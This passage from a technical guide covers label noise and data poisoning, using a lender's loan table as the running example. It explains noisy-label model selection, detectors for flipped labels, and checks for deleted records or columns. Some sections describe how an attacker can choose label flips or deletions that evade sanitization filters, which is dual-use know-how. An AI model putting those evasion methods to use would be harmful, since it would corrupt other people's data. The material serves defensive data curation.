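| Instance-dependent | Co-teaching | 69.9% | 43.3% | 45.9% | 55.9% |
| Instance-dependent | Self-supervised | 65.8% | 41.0% | 46.5% | 55.3% |

Under symmetric noise, the measured scores are within 0.1 points of the expected ones, and the better model ranks first. Under instance-dependent noise, both models score higher than expected, presumably because they learned some of the errors. The self-supervised model scores 5.5 points higher than expected and the other 2.6, which is enough to put the self-supervised model ahead even though it is the worse of the two.

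The flip rate was the same in both cases, so the lender can't judge from it alone whether a ranking is reliable. The experiment does not show how common reversals are, because Bernhardt and colleagues deliberately gave the self-supervised model less regularization and expected it to do worse under instance-dependent noise.

They also tested how much relabelling it takes to correct the ranking. After they relabelled the 10% of images that seemed most worth checking, the two models were almost tied, at 49.97% and 49.90%. Relabelling 20% put the better model 0.6 points ahead, still much less than its true lead of 4.2 points. They generally recommend cleaning the evaluation labels to an acceptable level before spending the rest of the budget on the training set.

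### Choosing when to stop training

A neural network trained on noisy labels often improves at first and then gets worse as it memorizes wrong labels. Early stopping means keeping the version from before this decline, usually the one with the best validation score. If the validation labels are also noisy, that score might peak before or after the network is at its best.

In Chen and colleagues' experiments, choosing a model by its accuracy on noisy validation labels usually gave a good one. They corrupted the labels of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and set aside 5,000 of them for validation. With 40% of labels flipped evenly across the other classes, the network had a true accuracy of 74.2% at the end of training, while the version with the best noisy validation score had 90.1%. With 40% of labels flipped between similar classes, such as deer and horses, this form of early stopping raised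 true accuracy from 79.5% to 89.1%.

Another experiment used Clothing1M, a dataset of a million clothing photographs with real label errors. The model chosen using 14,000 noisy validation labels was 69.1% accurate, compared with 69.0% for the one chosen using clean labels.

Results on medical images were more mixed. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ten methods for learning from noisy labels, and ordinary training, on seven datasets. The next table shows the true accuracy of ordinary training at different stopping points. In practice, a developer could not find the best stopping point, because doing so requires the correct test labels.

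| Images and label errors | Best stopping point | Chosen with noisy validation labels | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 20% symmetric | 94.4% | 91.3% | 84.0% |
| Tissue slides, 50% symmetric | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| Tissue slides, 50% instance-dependent | 76.6% | 76.3% | 56.5% |
| Tissue slides, 90% symmetric | 13.4% | 9.7% | 10.2% |
| Retinal images (DRTiD), real errors | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
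| Retinal images (Kaggle DR+), real errors | 70.7% | 67.2% | 65.6% |
| Chest radiographs (CheXpert), real errors | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

The noisy validation labels worked well at flip rates of 20% and 50%. They were useless at 90%, as we would expect from Chen and colleagues' second assumption. The tissue slides have nine classes, so at that rate Ma and colleagues' formula gives each wrong label a probability of 11.25% and the correct one 10%.

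For the chest radiographs, early stopping did worse than finishing the training. Software had extracted the training labels from radiologists' reports, and the researchers treated uncertain findings as negative. Radiologists labeled the test set from the images, and findings they considered uncertain but likely counted as positive. Choosing a model by the validation labels may therefore have favored one that fit a different definition of disease from the one used in the test. A lender would have a similar problem if payments 30 days late were marked as defaults in its validation file but its reviewers counted only those more than 90 days late.

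Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, present Label Wave, a method that doesn't use validation labels. After each pass through the training set, it counts the training examples whose predictions changed since the previous pass. This count usually falls while the network learns general patterns and rises when it starts to fit wrong labels. Label Wave smooths the count by averaging it over several recent passes, then selects the model at the first low point of that average.

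Label Wave leaves more records for training, but it depends on the network learning wrong labels later than correct ones. If all the wrong labels follow a simple rule, such as "self-employed borrowers always repay", the network may learn the rule as early as any true pattern. The count would then probably not rise when the network learns the errors.

### Choosing regularization and columns

The same issue arises when choosing regularization strength. In the earlier nearest-neighbour example with 20% random flips, copying the single nearest label was right 80% of the time, and a vote of the nearest 15 was right 99.6% of the time. On validation labels with the same random errors, the two methods score 68% and 79.8%. The vote's lead shrinks from about 20 points to 12, but the lender still correctly chooses it, the more strongly regularized method.

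Patterned flips can have the opposite effect on the choice. Models E and F could be decision trees that differ only in minimum leaf size. A tree with small leaves can isolate the mislabelled borrowers and reproduce their wrong labels, while one with large leaves groups them with other borrowers and may still predict their defaults correctly. The validation score would then favour small leaves. The lender can't solve this by always choosing strong regularization, because that can hide real differences between borrowers, as it did for the 40 self-employed borrowers in the earlier example.

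Feature selection (choosing which columns to keep) on corrupted data can do harm that lasts after the labels are repaired. In the earlier example, the number of missed payments alone gave an AUC of 0.72. If 5% of all labels flip at random, that AUC falls to about 0.65, and a weaker column with a true AUC of 0.55 falls to about 0.53. The order stays the same, but a lender that keeps only columns above a fixed cutoff, such as 0.54, would drop the weaker one.

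An attacker can make a strong column look worthless by flipping labels. Suppose that, among 10,000 loans, borrowers with three or more missed payments account for 600 defaults. Recording 500 of these as "repaid" gives those borrowers the same 5% default rate as everyone else, so the column that identifies them has an AUC of 0.50. If the lender drops the column and later corrects the labels, the retrained model will still lack its most useful attribute. The lender therefore has to repeat feature selection from the full list of columns after correcting a large number of labels.

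Selectively blanking attribute values can also mislead feature selection. It can make an important attribute look irrelevant, or make a column that marks missing incomes look like a strong predictor.

### Checking the loans on which models disagree

Reviewers can often choose between two models by checking a small number of loans, because they only need to check those on which the models disagree. When both models make the same prediction, they are either both right or both wrong, so the loan doesn't affect the difference in accuracy.

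In the earlier example, two models disagreed on 6% of loans, and the better one was right on about two-thirds of those. If reviewers check 70 randomly chosen disagreements, they have about an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. A random sample of all loans would need nearly 1,170 loans to contain 70 disagreements. At the review speed assumed for the reference set, checking only the 70 disagreements would take about 27 working hours, compared with about 450 for the full sample.

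*All models are wrong, some are useful* (Okanovic, Kirsch and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to many candidates. Its method, Model Selector, starts by treating all models as equally likely to be best. It then repeatedly selects the record whose label should most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best, asks a person for the label, and updates the probabilities. If the assumed error rate of the best model is *ε*, the probability of a model that predicted the label correctly rises by a factor of (1 − *ε*)/*ε* relative to that of a model that did not.

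With an *ε* of 10%, that factor is 9, so a few labels can make one model look like a clear winner. Assuming a higher error rate often worked better because it made the updates more cautious. In tests with more than 1,500 trained models and 16 datasets, the method needed up to 94% fewer labels than the strongest alternative to find the best model, and up to 72% fewer to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

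These methods compare candidates but don't measure their overall accuracy, because the loans that reviewers check are unusually difficult. If every candidate has learned the same flips, they will all agree on the mislabelled loans, and reviewers may never see those loans. The lender still needs a random reference set to detect that problem.

### A procedure for choosing

1. *Choose the metric before looking at any scores.* The lender should start from the cost of a missed default and of a wrongly refused loan. If it has evidence that label errors are random within each class, it can use balanced accuracy or AUC to rank models on the doubtful labels. Accuracy is safe for this purpose only if defaults and repaid loans have the same error rate and the errors are otherwise random.

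2. *Use the doubtful validation set to make a shortlist and the reference set to decide.* The lender has to weight each group in the reference set by its share of borrowers. If it tries many settings on the reference set, the winner's score will be too high, so it should keep some of the checked loans for a final test. When the reference set contains too few disagreements between the finalists, reviewers can check more of them in the validation set.

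3. *Require a lead that chance is unlikely to produce.* In a random sample of checked disagreements, count the loans that each model got right. For two models, the difference should be greater than 1.96 × √(number of disagreements). With 120 disagreements, that means a lead of at least 22 loans, such as 71 to 49. If the lender compares one model with 19 others, it should replace 1.96 with about 3.

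4. *Allow for patterned errors if only doubtful labels are available.* One wrong label can turn a win for one model into a win for the other, which changes the lead by two loans. If at most 3% of 2,000 validation labels are wrong, errors can change the lead by up to 120 loans, or 6 points. A larger lead in accuracy survives any pattern of flips in that set, although the lender must still allow for sampling error. Model D's lead of 2.8 points over model C was far below the limit of 8 points for a flip rate of 4%.

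5. *Compare the finalists separately for each group.* Model G would look better than model H until the lender tested them on rural borrowers. If a group is missing from all the evaluation data, the lender has no basis for choosing a model for that group.

The lender should not choose between the finalists yet if one model's lead on doubtful labels is too small and the lender cannot check enough of the disagreements. It should also wait if the reference set reverses a ranking from the validation set and nobody can explain why, since whatever caused the reversal may also have affected the training data. Until it has better labels, the lender can keep its current model, if it has tested that model on sound data, or have loan officers decide the applications on which the finalists disagree.

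A near tie on a large number of checked loans matters less, because the models are about equally accurate. The lender can choose the one that is cheaper to run or easier to explain, provided that neither does much worse for a particular group.

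## Finding flipped labels during curation

The lender could get better labels by having reviewers check all 10,000 loans, but at 23 minutes per loan, the rate assumed for the reference set, that would take about 3,800 hours. A detector saves time by flagging the records whose labels look most suspicious. Its recall is the share of flipped labels that it flags, and its precision is the share of flagged labels that are flipped.

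Suppose an attacker has flipped 500 labels. A detector finds 80% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of the 9,500 correct labels. It sends 875 loans to review, 400 of them with flipped labels, and misses the other 100 flips. Reviewers who picked loans at random would have to check about 8,000 to find 400 flips. The next table applies the same detector to other flip rates.

| Flip rate | Flips found | Correct labels flagged | Loans to review | Precision | Review time per flip found | Flips left |
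|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 575 | 14% | 165 minutes | 20 |
| 3% | 240 | 485 | 725 | 33% | 69 minutes | 60 |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 875 | 46% | 50 minutes | 100 |
| 10% | 800 | 450 | 1,250 | 64% | 36 minutes | 200 |
| 20% | 1,600 | 400 | 2,000 | 80% | 29 minutes | 400 |

The number of false alarms barely changes with the flip rate, so reviewers have to check the most loans per flip found when flips are rare. They should also check a random sample of the loans the detector did not flag, to estimate how many flips it missed. At a flip rate of 5%, about 1.1% of those loans have flipped labels, so a sample of 300 would contain about three.

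The lender has several kinds of check to choose from, listed here roughly from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | What the lender needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Label history | A log of changes with names and dates | Labels that were already wrong on entry |
| Annotator checks | Two labels for some loans, or planted loans with known answers | Mistakes that all annotators share |
| Similar records | A measure of similarity between loans | Flips that lie close together |
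| Predictions from models trained on other records | Several training runs | Errors that follow a learnable pattern |
| Influence scores | Access to the inside of a trained model | Flips that do harm only as a group |
| Expert review | Original documents and experts' time | Cases that the documents do not settle |

### Change logs and annotators

A change log, such as the signed database described earlier, catches every flip made after the data arrived, if nobody can bypass it. It also records the staff's honest corrections, and the more of these there are, the lower its precision. The lender should therefore sort the changes by person, date and direction before checking them against payment histories.

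Entry dates can help even when the first label was wrong. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes an early defence based on the idea that an attack affects only short periods of a long data collection. If the 10,000 loans arrived in 50 batches of 200, each batch should contain about 20 defaults. Fewer than one batch in 100,000 would have four or fewer defaults by chance. A change in the type of borrower could also cause such a low count, so the lender still has to read the files.

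Comparing annotators requires a measure that allows for lucky agreement. Two loan officers who each mark a random 10% of loans as defaults will agree on 82% of them. Kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the officers actually agree on 95% of loans, *κ* is 0.13 / 0.18, or 0.72. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026), a review of 400,000 scanned documents, reports a *κ* of 0.74 for its reviewers on a sample of 1,500. *κ* measures how consistent the reviewers are, but not how many wrong labels the comparison would find.

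The lender can test each annotator with planted questions, which are loans with known outcomes mixed into the annotator's normal work. If an annotator records 20% of defaults as repaid, the chance of labeling 30 planted defaults all correctly is 0.8³⁰, or about 0.1%. Thirty randomly chosen loans would be a much weaker test, because only about three would be defaults, and the annotator would label all three correctly about half the time. An annotator who flips only 5% of defaults would still label all 30 planted defaults correctly about 21% of the time. An annotator who flips only self-employed borrowers' defaults would always pass if the planted loans included no self-employed borrowers.

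The lender can also compare the share of defaults that each annotator records, if it assigns loans at random. An honest annotator should record about 100 defaults among 1,000 loans. A count of 60 would be strong evidence of a problem, but 80 would not, because at least one of ten honest annotators would record 80 or fewer about one time in six.

### Comparing a loan with its neighbours

Nearest-neighbour relabelling, which Paudice and colleagues proposed in 2018 as a defence against label flipping, compares each record with those whose attributes are most similar. If a large enough majority of these neighbours share a different label, the method gives the record that label. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) defines a simple version that flags a record's label if most of its ten nearest training examples have a different one.

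This works well when similar records nearly always have the same true label, as with many images. It works less well for loans, because most borrowers who default looked much like others who repaid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 similar borrowers defaulted, and an attacker records 30 of those defaults as "repaid". Since 93% of the labels in this group are now "repaid", the ten-neighbour vote flags nearly all of the 70 correctly recorded defaults and almost none of the 30 flips. Automatically relabelling the flagged loans would change those correct defaults to "repaid" too, so the lender should use the vote only to select loans for review.

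### Confident learning

Confident learning compares labels with predictions from models that did not train on the same records. It also adjusts for the fact that some labels are harder to predict than others. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, set out several versions. One works as follows:

1. Split the table into five parts. For each part, train a model on the other four and use it to predict the risk of default for the loans in the part left out.
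2. Calculate a threshold for each label, which is the average predicted probability of that label among the loans that carry it. Suppose this gives 55% for "default" and 92% for "repaid".
3. Assign each loan a confident label if its predicted probability exceeds one of the thresholds. A loan with a 70% risk becomes a confident default. One with a 5% risk has a 95% chance of repayment, so it becomes confidently repaid. One with a 30% risk gets no confident label.
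4. Count the loans by recorded and confident label, and scale each row up to include the loans without a confident label.
5. For each recorded label, flag the estimated number of wrong labels, starting with the loans whose recorded label has the lowest predicted probability.

If the 500 flips are random, the table's 1,400 recorded defaults include 450 loans that were repaid, and its 8,600 loans recorded as repaid include 50 that defaulted. The count matrix might look like this.

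| Recorded label | Confident default | Confidently repaid | No confident label | Estimated wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 700 | 300 | 400 | 300 / 1,000 × 1,400 = 420 |
| Repaid | 60 | 5,940 | 2,600 | 60 / 6,000 × 8,600 = 86 |

The method would flag 506 loans, close to the true number of flips, but not all of them would have flipped labels. The separate thresholds still help because a true default with a predicted risk of 30% does not add to the estimated number of errors, even though the model's best guess is "repaid".

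A simpler method flags every loan whose label differs from the prediction. Wen, Kalander and colleagues (2021), in *An Ensemble Noise-Robust K-fold Cross-Validation Selection Method for Noisy Labels*, give formulas for the records that such a method keeps. With two labels, random flips at rate *r* and a model with true accuracy *a*, their assumptions imply that

recall = *a*, and precision = *ra* / (*ra* + (1 − *r*)(1 − *a*))

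At a flip rate of 5%, precision is 32% for a model with 90% accuracy, 50% for one with 95% and 84% for one with 99%. Precision is 50% when the model's error rate equals the flip rate. The useless model that never predicts default is also 90% accurate. It would flag all 1,400 recorded defaults, which gives the same precision of 32%, but miss all 50 hidden defaults.

Wen and colleagues repeated the procedure five times on 50,000 photographs with 20% of the labels flipped. They kept a photograph if the prediction matched its label at least twice. They rejected 12,889 photographs, including 9,847 of the 10,000 with flipped labels, for a recall of 98% and a precision of 76%. When they flipped no labels, the method still rejected 3,341 photographs.

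### How well detectors perform

Pickler and colleagues compared detectors in 17 tests with images and tables. Each detector had to flag as many records as there were wrong labels, so its precision equaled its recall. The most consistent method trained a single network on all the records and averaged its predictions over every pass through the data. It then flagged the records where the averaged prediction for another label exceeded the one for the recorded label by the most. The next table compares this method with the version of confident learning described above.

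| Data and wrong labels | Confident learning | Averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Credit card fraud, 20% random | 64.1% | 88.5% |
| Fetal heart-rate records, 20% random | 59.4% | 69.4% |
| Satellite measurements, 20% random | 88.3% | 89.3% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 20% random | 90.7% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, 20%, each class mislabelled as one other | 66.9% | 93.9% |
| Clothing1M photographs, 38% real errors | 61.6% | 71.6% |
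| Food-101N photographs, 19% real errors | 55.3% | 64.9% |

The fraud data are the closest to the lender's, but the training set had only 1,107 records, and the researchers had reduced the number of honest transactions so that a third of the records were fraudulent. Confident learning's result also varied by about five points between runs. Both detectors would probably have lower precision if fraud were rarer and the flip rate were 5%.

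Confident learning found far fewer errors in CIFAR-10 when all the mislabelled images of a class received the same wrong label. Real errors were also harder to find than random ones, even with the better method.

Having people check flagged labels is another way to measure precision. When Northcutt and colleagues used confident learning on ten test sets, crowd workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flagged errors they checked. The share ranged from 15% for MNIST's handwritten digits to 90% for AudioSet's sound clips. MNIST had the fewest confirmed errors, 15 among 10,000 images, so most of its flags were false. Workers also rejected many flags on unusual images, such as a photograph taken from inside an aeroplane.

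A detection method can rank suspect labels well and still misestimate how many are wrong. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*, confident learning separated right and wrong labels on CIFAR-100N with an AUC of 0.925, but estimated the error rate at 34.7% when it was 41.3%. In a test with 19.7% wrong labels, it estimated 22.9%, and its precision was 76%. The lender should instead estimate its flip rate from a random reference set.

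The weakest result comes from Larson and Leach, who compared confident learning with a full human review. About 10.5% of the 400,000 labels were wrong, and at its default settings the method found fewer than a quarter of the errors. Many errors followed the same pattern throughout the dataset, so the model learned the pattern and predicted the same wrong labels.

### Influence and data-valuation scores

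Influence functions estimate how a model's predictions would change if one training record were given more or less weight. A record's *self-influence* is its estimated effect on the model's error on that same record. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains that mislabelled records often have high self-influence because the model must change more to fit them than to fit correctly labelled records, whose labels are supported by other records.

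For logistic regression without regularization, the size of this score is

(*p* − *y*)² × *x*ᵀ*H*⁻¹*x*

where *p* is the predicted risk, *y* is the recorded label (1 for default and 0 for repaid), *x* holds the attributes, and *H* describes how sharply the training loss curves around the fitted weights. The first factor measures how surprising the label is, and the second how unusual the borrower is. A loan recorded as repaid with a predicted risk of 90% has a first factor of 0.81. A loan with a risk of 45% has only 0.20, but if its second factor is four times as large, the two loans get the same score. The lender may therefore end up reviewing many correct labels of seasonal workers with unusual incomes.

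Calculating each training record's exact influence on a large network takes too much computation, so researchers use approximations. *f-INE* (2025) tested several on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels randomly made wrong. Its own method had nearly the same recall as TracIn, which follows the effect of each record during training. On average, it did 3.83% better than standard influence functions and 13.85% better than another approximation, TRAK. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025) instead scores each training record by its effect on a validation set, and reports better detection than four earlier methods at every noise level tested. Such a score depends on the validation labels, so if they contain the same flips, correct training labels may look harmful.

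Data valuation is a related method that measures how much a record improves a model's score on trusted data. The simplest version trains the model with and without the record. Koh and colleagues describe a defence from 2008, Reject on Negative Impact, that adds each doubtful record to a trusted set and rejects it if the model changes too much. This requires a training run for every record, and it can miss flips that cause harm only in combination, like the seven in the earlier group of 40 self-employed borrowers.

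### Language models as checkers

A language model that labels loans from their payment histories does not learn from the lender's labels, so it does not pick up their error patterns, although it can still make systematic mistakes. The lender should hide the recorded labels from the model, as it would from human reviewers.

Larson and Leach tested four language models on document classification. Llama 4 Maverick was right on 73% of pages with corrected labels when given only the category names, and on 80% when also given a description of each category. The descriptions made the smallest model, Mistral 7B, slightly less accurate. The experiment did not measure error detection, but a checker that is right on 80% of pages would disagree with about a fifth of the correct labels. If 10.5% of labels were wrong, fewer than 40% of the labels it flagged would be wrong, even if it caught every error.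 Newer models may do better, and payment histories may be easier to classify than scanned pages, so the lender should test its own checker on the reference set.

### Expert review and the order of relabelling

Expert review is the most reliable check when original documents exist. Larson and Leach needed seven student volunteers and about two years to review their 400,000 documents. The students marked each document "yes", "no" or "unsure" according to whether it met the written criteria for its label. The project lead then checked every "no" and "unsure" answer and a sample of the "yes" answers.

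The full review also found an error rate of 9.0%, not counting documents that fitted more than one category. An earlier check of a sample of 16,000 training documents had found 8.1% on the same basis, and the difference is larger than sampling error. About half of all the errors were documents that fitted none of the 16 categories. Loan data can have the same problem while a loan is still running, because neither "default" nor "repaid" is correct yet.

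Bernhardt and colleagues rank records so that a limited number of reviews corrects as many labels as possible. For a record with one label, their priority score is

priority = −ln(predicted probability of the recorded label) − entropy of the prediction

The first term is large when the label is probably wrong. Entropy measures how evenly the prediction is spread over the possible labels. Subtracting it moves ambiguous records down the list, because reviewers need more opinions to settle them.

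Suppose the lender used three labels: "default", "repaid late" and "repaid on time". Two loans are recorded as defaults, and the model gives that label a 5% probability for both, so the first term is 3.0. For one loan, the model gives 94% to "repaid on time" and 1% to "repaid late", which makes the entropy 0.25 and the priority 2.7. For the other, it gives the two remaining labels 48% and 47%, which makes the entropy 0.86 and the priority 2.1. Reviewers would check the first loan before the second because they are more likely to agree quickly on its correct label.

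With only two labels, the formula simplifies to (1 − *p*) × ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), where *p* is the predicted probability of the recorded label. It ranks loans with *p* below 50% in the same order as *p* alone would, so the lender can simply start with the lowest *p*. This fits Bernhardt and colleagues' finding that the entropy term helped less with their yes-or-no labels for chest radiographs.

The researchers simulated relabelling with real annotators' answers, so new labels could also be wrong. Their best methods corrected labels up to four times as efficiently as random review. Even a standard network needed only a third as many annotations as random review to make 90% of the radiograph labels correct, and 40% as many for photographs. But 87.3% of the radiograph labels were already correct, so reaching 90% meant correcting only about a fifth of the errors, and later errors are usually harder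 to find.

In a separate test, 30% of the labels on 5,000 training photographs were wrong, and the researchers relabelled about a third of the photographs. The next table shows the trained model's accuracy on a correctly labelled test set.

| Model that ranked the photographs | Model tested | Before cleaning | After cleaning | Trained on all-correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 64.1% | 68.4% | 73.6% |
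| Self-supervised | Standard | 64.1% | 70.9% | 73.6% |
| Self-supervised | Self-supervised | 78.7% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

The better ranking recovered 72% of the accuracy the standard model had lost, while the standard ranking recovered 45%. The order of review therefore matters, as well as the number of reviews.

Bernhardt and colleagues advise using a separate ranking model to clean a test set. The lender would train this model only on its test set and not use or evaluate it for anything else. They also warn that if most labels are wrong, reviewing cases at random can work better than following a model's ranking.

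### Why deliberate flips escape

All these detectors look for labels that disagree with something else in the data, so an attacker can evade them by choosing flips that agree with it. In the group of 40, for example, the seven flips left 19 loans recorded as defaults and 21 as repaid, so a model trained on the file gives these borrowers a default risk of about 47%. The seven false labels match the model's prediction, and the detector flags the 19 correct defaults instead. Reviewers who check all 19 will find nothing wrong and may conclude that the group's labels are sound.

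This attack combines three ways to avoid detection. The flips are near the decision boundary, where either label is plausible. They are among similar borrowers, so the false labels match those of their neighbours. They also change the model the detector relies on. A recall of 80% measured on random flips does not apply to these flips.

Koh and colleagues showed how well an attacker who plans for detection can avoid it. They tested five filters, each removing the most suspicious 5% of records in each class. Two measured distance from the centre of the class, one along all attributes and the other only along the line between the centres of the two classes. The other three flagged, respectively, records that a model fitted poorly, records far from their neighbours, and records with unusual combinations of attributes.

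The attackers added records equal to 3% of the training set. With each filter in place, their attacks still raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3% to as much as 24%, and that of a film-review classifier from 12% to 29%. The filters had stopped all the earlier attacks the researchers tried.

The attack succeeded because of two methods. The attackers placed many false records at the same few points, so that each had close neighbours. They also chose a bad model in advance and selected records that it would fit well, so the filter that removes poorly fitted records missed them. Without the second method, that filter held the spam error to 10%. The filter also greatly reduced the damage when the attackers guessed wrong about how the victim would train the model.

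These attackers invented attributes as well as labels. A version that only flipped labels, on records copied from the test set, did much less damage. Koh and colleagues conclude that the strongest attacks against such filters seem to require control of the attributes. That should reassure the lender somewhat, because someone who can only flip labels has to use the borrowers already in the table. But the flipping method came from an attack that wasn't designed to avoid filters, so an attacker who chose which labels to flip with filters in mind might do more damage.

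### What trusted data and annotator records add

Koh and colleagues note that effective defences usually need information from outside the suspect dataset. For example, a detector by Paudice and colleagues measures each record's distance only to trusted records, so false records cannot make one another look normal. The lender can do something similar by training its detector on the reference set. It is still unclear whether a small trusted set is enough, and an attacker who corrupts that set defeats the defence.

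The group of 40 is such a small share of the 6,000 training loans that even 870 randomly chosen loans would include only about six borrowers like them. The lender would need about 60 such borrowers to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between the group's true default rate of 65% and the recorded 47.5%.

Annotator records can reveal much smaller attacks. Suppose the 40 loans were randomly assigned to four annotators, ten each, and one annotator made all seven flips. If those seven loans were the only defaults among that annotator's ten, the annotator recorded no defaults, while the other three recorded 19 in 30 loans. If the labels had nothing to do with who assigned them, the chance of one given annotator recording none of the 19 would be about 1 in 2,400. But a lender that compares four annotators in each of 100 groups makes 400 such comparisons, so it should treat this result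 as a reason to check the ten loans rather than as proof. If the attacker edited the finished file instead, only the change log can provide similar evidence.

### Telling error from intent

A payment history that contradicts a label proves that the label is wrong, but not why. Errors that all go in one direction do not prove intent either. Larson and Leach corrected 3,878 documents labelled "letter", and 84% of them were memos. This pattern could arise without an attack because the dataset's creators had never published definitions of the categories.

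People's actions can provide evidence that they flipped labels deliberately. Someone may have used an account to change labels outside its owner's duties, or a broker may have altered only loans that earned a commission. The lender also has reason to investigate an annotator who labels obvious test loans correctly but similar ordinary loans wrongly.

The lender should first test innocent explanations. If software misreads irregular payments, the errors should appear on all loans with such payments, whoever handled them. If they appear only in one annotator's work, that person may still have misunderstood the definition of default. Asking the annotator to relabel some of the loans and explain each decision can help distinguish a misunderstanding from a deliberate choice. Reviewers should save the original labels and the log before correcting anything, because a corrected file no longer shows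 who recorded what.

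## Finding removed attributes and missing groups during curation

Unlike a flipped label, a removed column, value or record is no longer in the file for a reviewer to check. To find what is missing, the lender has to compare the file with something else, such as a written description, an earlier version, a count from another source or the original documents.

### Checking the file against a schema

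A schema lists the columns a table should have and the values each may contain. The lender could write this schema for its 10,000 loans.

| Column | Type | Allowed values | Most blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Category | Salaried, self-employed, contract, seasonal | 0% |
| Income | Dollars | 1 to 1,000,000 | 3% |
| Loan amount | Dollars | 500 to 50,000 | 0% |
| Missed payments | Whole number | 0 to 60 | 0% |
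| Label | Category | Default, repaid | 0% |

A program can test the file against these rules in seconds. The test fails if someone has deleted the missed-payments column, or if 4.5% of incomes are blank, the smallest share in the blanking attacks described earlier. But a file without any seasonal workers would pass every rule in the table, because a list of allowed values does not require each value to appear. The lender should therefore add rules for the expected number of rows and the minimum number of records in each category.

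Google's TensorFlow Data Validation and Amazon's Deequ, both named in *Auto-Validate* (2021), are tools for this work. Engineers write rules that describe normal data, and the tools test each new delivery against them. One data feed can have hundreds of columns, so experts usually write rules only for the important ones. The system in *Auto-Validate by-History* (2023) instead generates rules from earlier deliveries of a recurring feed.

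Suppose 2% of incomes, or 200, were blank in earlier versions of the lender's table, with a standard deviation of about 14 from chance alone. A new version with 450 blanks would be about 18 standard deviations above the usual count. But if the first version already had 450 blanks, a rule based on past versions would not flag it. An attacker could also add 20 blanks to each new version, and each increase would be small enough to look like chance. The lender should therefore compare each version with a fixed early one as well as with the most recent.

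### Comparing versions

A published dataset can change without notice. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, compared the descriptions of US federal health datasets with archived copies. According to *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), a forum post that quotes their results, 114 of 232 datasets had changed substantially, and only 15 of the 114 had any note of the change. In 106 of the 114, someone had replaced "gender" with "sex".

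A schema test would report a renamed column as one missing column and one unexpected column. It is harder to establish whether the values still mean the same thing. *Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows*, from The Journalist's Resource, explains that the study compared wording, not numbers, so it would not have detected blanked values. Many datasets had no archived copy to compare, so the results may not be representative. A lender that relies on outside data should keep its own copy of every version it receives.

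KFF's *Disappearing Federal Data*, a review of federal health datasets as of August 2025, found that the government had deleted some sociodemographic variables from some of them. Most of the changes it identified concerned race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or gender identity.

Most differences between versions probably have more ordinary causes. *Barriers to Working With National Health Service England's Open Data* describes datasets whose column names or order changed without documentation, and attributes this to carelessness or a lack of interest in how people use the data. It recommends a change log for every dataset that gives the reason for each change. With such a log, the lender would only need to investigate the differences it does not explain.

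### What checksums and signatures prove

A checksum works like the hash described earlier. If the lender's checksum matches the one the vendor published, the file almost certainly arrived unchanged. But someone who can replace both the file and the published checksum can make the two checksums match. A digital signature prevents this because only the holder of a secret key can produce it.

What a signature protects depends on what the source signs. The next table shows which changes an auditor would detect.

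| What the source signs | Altered value | Blanked value or removed column | Deleted record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each value separately | Yes | No | No |
| Each record as a unit | Yes | Yes | No |
| Each record with a serial number, plus the total | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The whole file | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The attacks by Koyuncu and colleagues exploit the "No" entries. In their example, a sensor signs the records it sends to a data provider. If the sensor numbered its records from 1 to 10,000 and signed the numbers and the total, the provider could not withhold record 4,211 without leaving a visible gap.

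*Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* claims that its attack is immune to data sanitation (defences that look for harmful records) because the attacker does not add or change any records. This is true of filters that inspect only the remaining records, but the serial numbers would still reveal the attack.

Auditors who use serial numbers also need a signed list of legitimate withdrawals to explain the gaps. Neither serial numbers nor hashes can reveal loans that a branch never entered.

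### Comparing group shares with an outside figure

If 12% of the lender's borrowers are rural, a table of 10,000 loans should include about 1,200 of them. Suppose it includes 900. If each record had a 12% chance of being rural, the standard deviation of the count would be

√(10,000 × 0.12 × 0.88) = 32.5

The shortfall of 300 is about nine standard deviations, far too large to be plausibly due to chance. The cause could still be innocent. For example, a rural branch may store its loans in a different system.

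If a lender tests 20 groups and investigates every group whose count is more than two standard deviations from the expected number, it has about a 60% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent. Raising the limit to three standard deviations lowers the chance to about 5%. The next table shows how many deletions it would take to reach that higher limit.

| Group's true share | Expected loans | Standard deviation | Shortfall that reaches the limit | Share of the group missing |
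|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1,200 | 32.5 | 98 loans | 8% |
| 2% | 200 | 14.0 | 42 loans | 21% |
| 0.2% | 20 | 4.5 | 14 loans | 70% |

The test is therefore weak for small groups, and it misses small, targeted deletions even in large ones. In an earlier example, deleting 13 defaults by self-employed borrowers reversed a model's prediction for similar borrowers. If self-employed borrowers make up 15% of the 6,000 training records, deleting 13 lowers the group's count by only half a standard deviation.

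The lender can find those 13 deletions by matching every loan number in its accounting system, the source of its reference set, against the dataset. This check needs no statistics and works for groups of any size. Checking a random sample by hand is much less reliable, because a sample of 300 loans would have only about a 48% chance of including at least one of them.

When the lender has no such list, the outside figure has to describe the right population. National statistics might show that 12% of adults live in rural areas, but rural adults may borrow less often or use other lenders. The figure also has a margin of error. If the 12% came from a survey of 1,000 borrowers, the shortfall in the example would be less than three standard deviations instead of nine.

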